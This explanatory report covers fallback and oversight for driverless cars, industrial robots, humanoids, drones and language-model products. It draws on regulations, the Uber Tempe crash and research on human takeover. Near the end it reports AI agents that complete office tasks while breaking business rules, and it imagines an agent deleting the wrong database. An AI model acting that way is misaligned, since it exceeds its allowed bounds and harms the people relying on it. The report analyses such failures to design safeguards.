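California's DMV announced new rules for autonomous vehicles on April 28, 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Several of them address problems like those in the power cut. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local officials can use electronic boundaries to keep driverless cars out of an emergency area (ABC7 News, *Driverless cars can now get citations*). Companies must also report more about immobilised vehicles. The DMV can limit a fleet's size, or where, how fast and in what weather it drives (Transport Topics, *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*).

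California earlier called a minimal risk condition a "low-risk operating condition". The January draft instead defines it as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. This is easier to check but less demanding in one respect, because a car that blocks an ambulance can satisfy it. The rules on response times and emergency areas are therefore necessary, although a 30-second answer helps only if the person who answers can get the car moved.

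In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulations set common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles. The drafts use the term "mitigated risk condition", which is more accurate than "minimal risk condition".

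The draft rules also required companies to report when a car failed to reach this condition as needed. In an April comment on the draft, SAE's *ADS* (2026) pointed out that companies would not have to report a car that reached it but stopped in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other road users on the way. The draft did not define an unsafe place to stop. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle regulations, lists further changes to the fallback and data-recording requirements before the final version. If the reporting gap remains, regulators could fail to learn of near misses that would warn them of another pull-over like Cruise's.

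## Fallback in robots

A robot arm bolted to a factory floor has an easier fallback than a car, because it can usually stop where it is without blocking anyone's way. Its designers can protect the people around it without trusting the software that plans its movements, by adding separate safety functions that limit how the arm may move and stop it if it exceeds a limit. These functions work the same way whether the plan comes from a fixed program or a neural network.

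### Three ways to stop

Engineers distinguish three categories of stop. A Category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once. Each joint then brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may swerve off its planned path. A Category 1 stop keeps the power on while the arm brakes along its path, then cuts it once the arm is still. A Category 2 stop also brakes under power, but leaves the power on afterward and holds the arm in place.

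Category 0 needs the least working equipment, so it is suitable when the control system itself is faulty. Category 2 lets the arm resume work quickly, but according to OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, sensors must keep checking for people while the arm is standing still under power.

A stop also protects people only until the robot restarts. OSHA describes an accident in which a worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The sensor then signalled that the way was clear, and the robot resumed its program and hit the worker. The sensor was working correctly, but cleaning its reflector should not have been enough to restart the robot.

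### Limits on force

Most industrial robots work behind fences. Where people share the space, designers can limit the robot's power and force so that it can touch someone without injuring them. They can choose a weak, slow robot, or fit a stronger one with joint sensors that stop it when it meets resistance.

The limits depend on the body part and on whether the person can move away. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) explains that ISO's method allows twice as much force in a brief impact as when the robot might clamp someone against something. This doubling does not apply to the skull, forehead or face, and under American guidance, designers should prevent contact with the face, temples and throat.

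The paper also argues that ISO's method may underestimate the danger of clamping, because the method considers only the energy lost in the collision. Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 20 kg hits a hand that weighs 0.6 kg. If the hand is free to move, the arm mostly pushes it along, and only about 3 percent of the arm's energy goes into squeezing it. But nearly all of the energy can go into squeezing the hand if it is flat on a table.

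For this reason, two identical robots can need different limits if one stands beside a wall. The tool also matters, because a gripper holding a knife needs very little force to cut someone. OSHA warns that even a robot that can lift only 3 kg and looks harmless may be very dangerous in some jobs.

### Keeping a distance

Designers can also make the robot stop before anyone reaches it. The distance this requires, as Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021) set out in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, is in essence

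*S* = *u*(*t*₁ + *t*₂) + *vt*₁ + *b* + *C* + *Z*

where *u* is the person's speed, *v* the robot's speed, *t*₁ the time the robot takes to react, *t*₂ the time it takes to stop and *b* the distance it covers while stopping. *C* is how far a hand can reach into the monitored zone before the sensor detects it, and *Z* allows for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

Take a person walking at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that is moving at 1 m/s. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds, then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. Without *C* and *Z*, the distance is

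1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.89 metres.

When the sensors cannot measure how fast a person is moving, a standard assumption is 1.6 m/s. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) gives 2 m/s for people less than half a metre away.

This calculation uses only positions, speeds and braking performance, not what the AI is trying to do. A separate safety function checks that the robot never exceeds the speed the designers assumed. The robot would stop at the same distance whether the AI was about to pass someone a screwdriver or hit them.

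But the robot also stops for things that are not people, such as a passing transport cart. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose using thermal cameras to tell people from objects, so the robot can keep working when a cart comes close. Bricher and Müller used neural networks to locate people, in some versions down to individual body parts, and slowed the robot only as much as the situation required. This shortened the robot's task by up to 15 percent, though they stress that their system is not a certified safety system.

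Both ideas make a safeguard depend on recognising people, which it did not need to do before. Clothing hides body heat, so a well-covered worker could look like a cart to a thermal camera. Recognition also takes time, and in the example above each extra tenth of a second means the robot must stop 0.26 metres farther away. If a neural network raised the reaction time from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, the robot would have to stop 1.93 metres away.

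### The current standard for industrial robots

ISO published the current edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). Part 1 is for manufacturers, and Part 2 is for the companies that install robots in a workplace. The previous edition dates from 2011, before robots commonly worked beside people. In 2016, ISO set limits on force, pressure and speed for such robots in a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new edition turns much of that specification into requirements.

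It also covers cybersecurity, since anyone who can change a robot's speed limit over a network can remove the protection. The new edition sorts robots into two classes and specifies how to measure the maximum force of Class I robots, according to *ISO 10218-1:2025* from ANSI, the American standards body. Part 2 has grown from 72 pages to 223. The United States has adopted both parts as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, although OSHA's manual still refers to the 2012 version.

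Part 1 excludes medical robots, robots that serve the public, household robots, equipment for lifting people and applications on mobile platforms. In many of these cases, a robot cannot simply stop.

### When cutting the power is dangerous

The table shows four robots for which a Category 0 stop can create a new hazard.

| Robot | What happens when the power goes | Safe state that remains | What must still work to reach it |
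|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid or other legged robot | It falls over | Sitting or kneeling, then power off | Balance control, leg motors, battery |
| Drone | It drops | On the ground, away from people | Most of the motors, battery, a way to find clear ground |
| Arm holding hot liquid | The liquid may spill, or the gripper may open | Container resting on a firm surface | Arm, gripper, a clear path to the surface |
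| Arm lifting a patient | The patient hangs in the air or falls | Patient lying on a bed | Brakes, and a way to lower the patient by hand |

A falling humanoid can do far more damage than a moving arm. A 60 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.7 metres releases about 410 joules, compared with 10 joules for the 20 kg arm from the earlier example moving at 1 m/s.

Digit, a humanoid robot made by the American company Agility Robotics, once relied on an external safety controller and would fall if the two lost contact, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Agility then put a safety controller inside the robot, separate from the main software, and added a Category 1 stop, which lets Digit come to a controlled stop before the power goes off. This was not enough to guarantee the safety of people nearby, so Agility still kept Digit behind barriers.

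The separation formula helps to explain the barriers. Suppose a humanoid 1.7 metres tall walks at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and needs one second and half a metre to stop and sit down. It has to start stopping when an approaching person is 2.36 metres away. If it might fall instead of sitting, the designers have to add roughly its height, for a total of about 4.1 metres, and few workplaces have that much room around every robot.

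In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid robot designed to work near people without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people, and stops or sits down if necessary. It also reports that humanoids with legs are still a bigger risk near people than similar robots on wheels. Stopping or sitting down is a sensible safe state, but AI now helps to decide when the robot should enter it. If the AI misses a person, Digit may keep walking, even if its controlled stop works well. Evidence for the fallback therefore has to include evidence of how reliably the robot detects people.

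A drone has even less room for error, because if it loses power 20 metres up, it hits the ground at about 71 km/h. Hovering gives it time to find a landing place, but it isn't a safe state because it lasts only as long as the battery. The drone has to land while it still has enough charge to reach a suitable place, and its route should keep clear ground within reach. If it loses all power over a crowd, only something like a parachute can protect the people below.

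For the arm carrying hot liquid, a gentle Category 1 stop is better than a Category 0 stop, and a spring can keep the gripper closed without power. The arm still has to put the container down eventually. If a fault leaves only a Category 0 stop, protection has to come from a lid and from keeping people out from under the arm.

Force limits meant to make accidental bumps harmless could prevent a robot from lifting a patient, since a 70 kg patient needs a lifting force of nearly 700 newtons. If the robot fails halfway through a lift, brakes can hold the patient in a sling for a while, but a sick person cannot stay there. The staff need a crank or a valve that lowers the patient slowly without the robot's software.

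Even an ordinary robot arm can stop in the wrong place, for example with someone's hand trapped beneath it. Rescuers would then need to move the arm without drive power, and Part 1 of the robot standard, ISO (2025), includes a section on doing this.

### A standard for robots that must balance

No published ISO standard yet covers the safety of industrial robots that have to balance. BSI, the British standards body, says that the standard for driverless trucks excludes such robots, that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of robots that move around, and that ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply in industry.

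ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It will cover robots that need active control to stay upright and that, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026 it was a committee draft, an early stage at which national standards bodies comment. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so the standard should appear around mid-2028. A separate second part, on installing these robots in a workplace, will follow.

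The draft will not settle every case in the table. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it leaves out humanoids in homes. It also excludes flying robots and dangerous loads such as molten metal.

Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) cites a projection that companies will ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026. But research on standards is limited. Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrate on physical safety, with much less work on standards.

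China, which has developed more than half of the world's humanoid models, is preparing its own rules. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan to write these standards by 2028. Zhou and Zhang's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the industry ministry also asked for comments on plans for mandatory humanoid standards, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety.

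### Hazards in the meaning of a task

Some newer robots run on a general model that turns camera images and a plain-language instruction into movement. Such a robot can attempt tasks nobody programmed it to do, which creates hazards unrelated to how it moves.

Suppose a nurse asks a care-home robot to bring a resident's evening tablets. The robot picks up the wrong box, crosses the room slowly, stops at the correct distance and hands the box over gently. The resident then swallows someone else's heart medicine. The fallback never starts, because the robot has passed every check on force, speed and separation, and no monitor has detected the mistake.

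Designers can use simple devices to check for some of these hazards. The robot could keep medicines in a locked drawer that opens only if the barcode on the box matches the resident's prescription. This check works however badly the model reads labels. Similarly, a temperature sensor and a rule against handing over anything hotter than 50 °C would stop the robot from giving a child boiling tea, even if the model recognised neither the tea nor the child.

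Each of these rules covers only a danger that somebody anticipated. A bottle of drain cleaner at room temperature, for example, passes the temperature check. Ramnauth and colleagues give "don't touch the stove" as an example of a rule that a robot can follow while a learned model chooses its other actions. That rule is easy to enforce because the stove stays in one place. Enforcing "don't give people anything that will hurt them" would require the checker to understand almost as much as the robot does.

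China's proposed ethics standard for humanoids would require a robot to get the user's confirmation before making intimate physical contact. A force sensor cannot distinguish welcome contact from unwelcome contact of the same strength, so the rule leaves the decision to the user.

Stopping can be the wrong response to these hazards too. If the robot detects that it is holding out the wrong tablets, freezing would leave them within reach of a resident who may be confused. It should instead pull its arm back and return the box. The right fallback therefore also depends on what the robot is holding and who is in front of it.

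### Letting a foundation model choose the fallback

One response is to let a foundation model, a large model trained on very broad data, choose the fallback. Marco Pavone's group at Stanford helped develop two systems that do this, AESOP (2024) and FORTRESS (2025). Both have to deal with the slowness of large models, because a drone flying at 5 m/s covers 15 metres while a model reasons for three seconds.

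AESOP uses a fast check and a slow one. The fast check uses a language model to convert a description of the scene into a list of numbers, which it compares with those from normal operation. If the scene looks unusual, a larger language model reasons about what is wrong and chooses from a set of fallback plans, such as landing at different sites. Meanwhile, the controller keeps the drone on a path from which it can still carry out any of the plans. In the paper's tests, the fast check detected unusual scenes better than GPT models that reasoned about them in words.

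FORTRESS does the slow reasoning in advance. During normal operation, a model that handles both images and text identifies places the robot could retreat to and failures it might face. When a monitor triggers the fallback, faster software plans a route to one of those places and avoids areas made dangerous by what is in them, such as a fire. In the paper's tests, FORTRESS distinguished safe from unsafe situations more accurately than slow reasoning models that had to answer on the spot, and it improved safety in simulation and on a real drone.

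The fallback now depends on another AI, which can also be wrong. Ramnauth and colleagues similarly write that many of the checks developers add to conversational AI are "themselves learned and error-prone". The model that controls the robot and the one that chooses its fallback may also share blind spots, as an AI and its monitor can.

This objection is weaker against AESOP than against FORTRESS. AESOP chooses from a list of plans that engineers can examine beforehand. If they have made sure that every plan is tolerable, a wrong choice means a failed delivery or a long walk for the operator to collect the drone. FORTRESS can pick a retreat that no engineer has examined, which makes it more useful in unfamiliar places but makes its safety harder to assure. Both systems also depend on the problem being detected.

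An AI fallback should also be compared with the fixed fallback it would replace. Suppose the fixed fallback is to land immediately, which would be wrong in 50 of every 1,000 emergencies, and the model would choose wrongly in 20. The model would then be an improvement. But the operator would need to test it in many realistic emergencies to establish those numbers, and the tests would still miss the most important emergencies, which are the ones nobody has thought to test. Until that evidence exists, the model should choose only among responses that conventional safeguards allow, and the robot should have a fixed response ready in case the model answers too late.

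## People as the fallback

The most common plan for handling AI errors is to have a person step in. A driver supervises the car, a doctor reads the model's advice before acting on it, and a remote operator watches the delivery robots on a screen. For this to work, the person has to notice the problem, understand it, have enough time, have the means to act, and still have the skill to do so. If each of these five conditions holds 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five hold only 59 percent of the time.

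Suppose one member of staff watches 40 delivery robots, and one robot's detector misses a pedestrian one metre ahead. At 1.2 m/s, the robot reaches the pedestrian in 0.8 seconds. To stop it in time, the member of staff would have to be looking at the right one of 40 video feeds, realise that the robot is not slowing down and press a button.

### The hardest tasks and the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this role is so difficult. She argued that designers automate a process partly because they consider the operator unreliable, but leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks tend to be the hard ones, and the operator rarely gets to practise them.

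Skills fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new temperature in a few moves, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. An operator who has spent years watching a computer do this may be a beginner again, but will have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

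A person taking over also needs to know what the process has been doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to respond within seconds must act without that knowledge.

Experiments on vigilance showed that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Asking operators to write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

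Bainbridge's most serious objection is that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell which of the computer's decisions are wrong. She called checking them "an impossible task". This is less of a problem for a pedestrian detector, since almost anyone who is looking can see that it has missed a child in a dinosaur costume, but it is difficult to keep somebody looking.

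### The Uber crash in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had a trained operator in the driver's seat. The table combines the car's recorded data with video of the operator, both from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
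| About 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
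| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down, then looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |
| 0 | | Hits the woman at 63 km/h |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

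Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms. If avoiding a collision required very hard or very sudden braking, the software waited while it checked the danger or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. At that point the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 19 m/s. Stopping from that speed at 7 m/s², the hardest braking the software would use, takes about 27 metres. The software was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether, so after the delay it only sounded an alert and prepared to slow down gently.

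The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber had arranged to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The emergency braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a British laboratory's track test of the same car model also found it either avoided a dummy or slowed down considerably. After the crash, Uber and Volvo solved both technical problems and left the factory braking on.

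Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars in autumn 2017. That operator had made notes and could also watch the road. Afterward, one operator did both, which let Uber run more cars. On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. A camera recorded this, but supervisors rarely checked the videos, even though the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in the previous year. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager.

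Each of these decisions was easier to defend assuming an attentive operator would make up for it. Together they left one distracted person as the only safeguard, and the car gave her a fifth of a second's warning.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed the company's failings as contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. But it described long distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency", and designers should plan for typical effects. Kroll and colleagues criticise AI developers for shifting the control of risk to operators and users. A more conscientious operator would have helped, but the car would have been just as dependent on the next operator.

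### Complacency and over-reliance

Automation complacency means monitoring a system inadequately, usually because it seldom fails. The NTSB cites evidence of it from air traffic control, aviation and the grounding of a passenger ship. The NTSB has also blamed driver inattention and over-reliance for two crashes of cars with driver assistance. Over-reliance means trusting a system more than its performance justifies, for example by accepting an output despite good reason to doubt it.

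People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so improving an AI component can make the person supervising it catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error on one trip in 100 and its driver catches 90 percent of these errors. One trip in 1,000 then ends in an accident. The developers then make the errors ten times rarer, but the driver now sees them so rarely that he catches only 20 percent. The accident rate falls by only a fifth, to one in 1,250 trips.

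### How long a takeover takes

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation, with 4,556 participants, almost all in driving simulators. The studies measured the time from a request or a visible danger until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for particular groups and situations ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

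Drivers took an average of 1.33 seconds longer to take over when they were holding a device such as a phone. They were one second faster the next time they took over, which supports Bainbridge's point about practice. A few studies also found that drivers took over about 1.4 seconds sooner when the request used sound or vibration than when it was purely visual.

The slow drivers matter more than the average. Eriksson and Stanton tested 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h) in non-urgent situations. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At that speed, a car travels about 85 metres in 2.72 seconds and about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) found that drivers with something else to do were slower and varied more.

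Many of the slowest drivers may have been in no hurry. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the average takeover time was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. But averages are a poor guide to safety even in emergencies. Martens and Zhang point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that collisions come from the outliers, that participants knew they were in an experiment, and that a quick takeover is not necessarily a good one. Suppose a car gives its driver ten seconds to take over, which is adequate according to one earlier review, and one driver in 200 needs longer. A fleet that makes 10,000 takeover requests a day would get 50 late responses, even if the average driver took less than three seconds.

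Takeover times measured in simulators may also be misleading. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of this research, notes that they can differ substantially from those in real cars.

### Drivers who supervise on real roads

Drivers of level 2 cars often take over without a request from the car. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in ordinary traffic. They studied the 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another car, and left out planned turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights.

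When drivers braked or steered, they started before the assistance switched off in 65.6 percent of cases, though typically by less than a tenth of a second. These drivers were evidently paying attention, but the danger often kept growing after they took over. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 percent of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off.

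Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, so it can fall even while the driver is braking. Suppose the gap is 20 metres and the car is closing at 5 m/s, which gives 4 seconds. If the driver reduces the closing speed by 1 m/s over the next second, the gap shrinks to 15.5 metres and the time to collision falls to 3.9 seconds, because the driver is not yet braking hard enough to increase it. Automatic emergency braking should therefore stay on throughout the handover, rather than switch off as soon as the driver touches a pedal.

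Wang and Zhou's data cannot show how often drivers miss a danger, because every recording is of a driver who took over.

### Help from a distance

Remote staff can either advise a robotaxi or drive it. An adviser might tell the car whether a vehicle stopped ahead will stay there or soon move off, as *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) suggests. A remote driver needs a wheel, pedals and a view from the car's cameras.

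Advising cars takes far fewer people than driving them remotely. If each car needs half a minute of advice per hour, one assistant could in principle serve 120 cars. If each needs five minutes of remote driving per hour, one driver could serve 12. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) mentions a company with 70 remote operators on duty at any time. If such a team looked after 3,000 cars, each person would cover about 43. That may be enough on an ordinary afternoon, but many requests can arrive at once, as they did during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025.

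Delay matters much more for remote driving than for advice. According to *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025), people can generally steer a car remotely if its video reaches them within 100 milliseconds. Their steering gets worse quickly beyond that and becomes nearly impossible above 500 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a car moves 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds and 7 metres in 500, so the remote driver is always steering from an outdated view.

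Good connections can meet this requirement. In a trial between two Hungarian cities, described in *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles*, the total delay averaged about 120 milliseconds, including delays from the software and the car's controls. The researchers considered this good enough for city speeds. But an average can conceal much longer delays. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) reports that remote driving works better with small, steady delays than with highly variable ones. A driver can learn to compensate by turning the wheel slightly early only if the delay stays about the same.

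Remote staff also lack a feel for the situation, which the operators Bainbridge described came in early to get. An assistant who answers a call from a car at a junction has not seen the previous five minutes and may not know that a pedestrian was standing beside the car just before the call.

### Approving an AI's advice

People who approve an AI's advice in an office or hospital usually have more time than a driver, and people who approve a software agent's steps often do too. The difficulty is more often whether they can judge the advice or steps at all.

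Bainbridge's impossible task is a serious problem when, for example, a hospital uses a model because it finds patterns in test results that doctors cannot see. A doctor can judge whether the model's answer is plausible but not whether it is right. Bainbridge's remedy is to have the computer make decisions using methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. For a neural network, that may mean giving up some of the performance that was the reason for using it.

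Checking also takes effort. Bainbridge cites an experiment from 1980 in which people did worse with a computer's help than without it. They still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

The volume of work can turn a check into a formality. Suppose an AI drafts 400 insurance decisions a day, and one employee has eight hours to approve them. That leaves 72 seconds for each. If it takes five minutes to open the file and check the facts, the employee can properly check 96 drafts a day. If they choose those at random and catch every error in them, they will find 24 percent of the errors on average. Choosing the riskiest drafts would prevent more harm, but if the employee signed all 400, people could wrongly assume that each one had been properly checked.

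The employee also needs information that did not come from the AI. If a model summarises a patient's record and leaves out an allergy, a doctor who reads only the summary cannot discover the omission. The doctor needs the record itself or a separate list of allergies.

### The accidents people prevent

Engineered systems depend on people to work, so people should not be seen mainly as a source of error. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that few engineering solutions would work without the variability of human behaviour, though engineers tend to treat it as a liability. Bainbridge similarly argues that written procedures cannot cover every possibility, so plant operators have to fill the gaps.

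Successful interventions are also easy to overlook. Before the crash in Tempe, Uber's cars had driven that test route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. The software did not properly account for such people, so operators probably had to brake to avoid hitting some of them. Uber's list of 37 crashes and incidents over the previous 18 months would not include these encounters, because they ended safely.

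Wang and Zhou's recordings show some of this work. They reviewed 749 takeovers that looked critical for safety. In 97 of them, the video showed a vehicle ahead that was missing from the car's recorded signals, appeared in them late or was recorded inconsistently. Some of these cars might have braked without the driver, but a company that removed the driver would have to find out how many.

Accident reports contain only the cases in which people failed, so they make people look worse than they are. A fair comparison would also include the dangers people dealt with and what the machine would have done without them.

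### When a human check counts as a safeguard

Bainbridge's advice depends on how quickly a failure becomes dangerous. If it takes only a few seconds, the response has to be automatic, whatever it costs. If an automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. If the process can safely wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a manual response is reasonable. For failures between these extremes, operators can gain time by using responses they have practised often on a realistic simulator.

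A safety case can therefore count a person as a safeguard if the company can show that:

1. Even slow people have enough time, after allowing for the time the machine itself needs to respond.
2. Something other than patience draws their attention to the problem, such as an alarm that does not depend on the AI.
3. They have information that the AI did not produce or select.
4. They can stop or overrule the machine, and their employer does not penalise them for doing so.
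5. The work is manageable on the worst day, not just on an average one.
6. They regularly practise what they would have to do.

The company also has to measure how many errors people catch, which it can do by planting known errors among the real ones and counting the misses. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to catch 300 planted errors in a row to show that they miss no more than about one in 100. If they catch 70 percent, the company can claim in its safety case that the check removes 70 percent of errors like the planted ones, and the rest of the system has to handle the other 30 percent. The company should tell reviewers afterwards which errors were planted, because Bainbridge warns that people stop trusting a computer that seems to fail more often.

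The grocery company could not rely on its member of staff to protect pedestrians, since a robot covers its stopping distance in less than a second. It could rely on them to help a robot that has pulled over at the kerb and cannot find a way past roadworks. The robot can wait there for ten minutes, call for help and send its camera pictures, and the worst result of a slow answer is a late delivery. Before relying on staff to help a robot stuck on a tram line, the company would have to find out how soon the next tram could arrive and how long its staff take to answer when several robots call at once.

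## Products built on language models

The grocery company might also use language models in its office to draft emails, write software and answer customers' questions about refunds. Speed limits and bumpers don't protect against a wrong sentence or software command. In *Building AI products* (2024), the technology analyst Benedict Evans described asking ChatGPT about an Indian visa application just after he had completed one. Most points in the answer were partly or completely wrong. Evans writes that people can treat such errors as a science problem and wait for better models, or treat them as a product problem and ask how to build useful products around models that designers should presume will get things wrong.

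Evans criticizes general-purpose chatbots as products because they give one confident answer, whereas a search engine's list of links suggests that the right one is probably among them. Evans also objects that chatbots give users no hint of which questions they can answer well. Designers can instead limit the product to a narrow domain, with buttons and forms that show what it is for, or hide the model inside another feature. If a tool only sorts the grocery company's complaints into "late", "damaged" and "missing", designers can plan for each of the three possible outputs being wrong.

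### How often current models are wrong

Models have improved a lot since 2024 but still make many mistakes on hard questions. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an independent test of factual recall, the most accurate model in December 2026 was Claude Fable 5.2, which got 79 percent of the questions right. Its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) was 67, so it got about 12 percent wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9 percent. These questions are harder than most that a shop's customers ask, because Artificial Analysis removed the ones that had become too easy.

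The most accurate model can still mislead people more often than a less accurate one. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined to answer. Fable 5.2's figures imply a rate of about 57 percent, while Gemini 4 Carbon's was 4 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon therefore gave wrong answers to at most 4 percent of all the questions, though it got fewer right than Fable 5.2. A low rate does not by itself make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

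Agents, which are language models that can operate other software, can complete a task but break rules in the process. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* tests them on office tasks in simulated email, spreadsheet and customer-record systems. The best model, Gemini 4 Neon, completed 94 percent of the objectives, but only 79.3 percent without breaking a business rule. A company that checked only whether the work was done would miss most of the failures. Progress has been fast. The best score was 48.6 percent in July 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026).

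Customer service looks harder still. In Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, agents must find the right policy in a large collection of documents and carry out a bank customer's request. The highest score listed is 51.3 percent, though some of the newest models may not have been tested.

### Checking and undoing

How much these error rates matter depends on what happens to the wrong outputs. Designers can sort uses by how cheaply a user or a program can check the output, and by whether anyone can undo its effect. A rough formula for the average loss per use is

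loss = *p* × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *r*) × *L*

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that a check catches in time, *r* the share of the damage that somebody can reverse and *L* the damage an error would do.

Suppose an agent tries to delete the wrong database once in 10,000 tasks, and losing the database would cost $1 million. Without a check or a way to undo the deletion, the average loss is $100 per task. Backups that recover 95 percent of the value reduce it to $5, and a check that catches nine in ten wrong deletions reduces it to 50 cents. Making the model twice as reliable would only halve each of these figures. Multiplying the safeguards' effects in this way is valid only if one error cannot defeat several of them, for example by deleting the backups as well.

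| Output | How cheaply can someone check it? | Can anyone undo it? | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft email | Cheaply, because the sender knows what they meant | Yes, until they send it | Preview, short delay before sending |
| Code run against tests | Cheaply, for whatever the tests cover | Usually, by restoring the old version | Tests, a copy of the data, staged release |
| Refund policy stated to a customer | Cheaply for the company, less so for the customer | Only in part, once the customer has spent money | Wording from a database, declining, handover to a person |
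| Deletion of a production database | Cheaply, if the software shows what it will delete | Only with a delay or separate backups | Narrow permissions, delayed deletion |

Google PAIR's *Errors + Graceful Failure*, a guide for product designers, describes how the risk of an error depends on the user's situation. Errors are less risky when the user is an expert and many different results would be acceptable, and more risky when the user is a novice, is distracted or needs one exact answer. An error in a draft email is therefore usually less risky for the sender than an error in an answer about a refund is for a customer, even if the same model wrote both texts.

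### Drafts and code

A draft email is the easiest of the four cases, as long as the software leaves sending to the user. Google's guide makes the same distinction with a running app, which may ask whether to start the timer when the user reaches their usual starting point but should not start it on a guess.

The remaining risk is that the user misses a wrong date or price in an otherwise good draft, since few people read the hundredth draft as carefully as the first. Software can compare order numbers and amounts with the company's records and highlight any that don't match. It can also hold each email for half a minute after the user presses "send".

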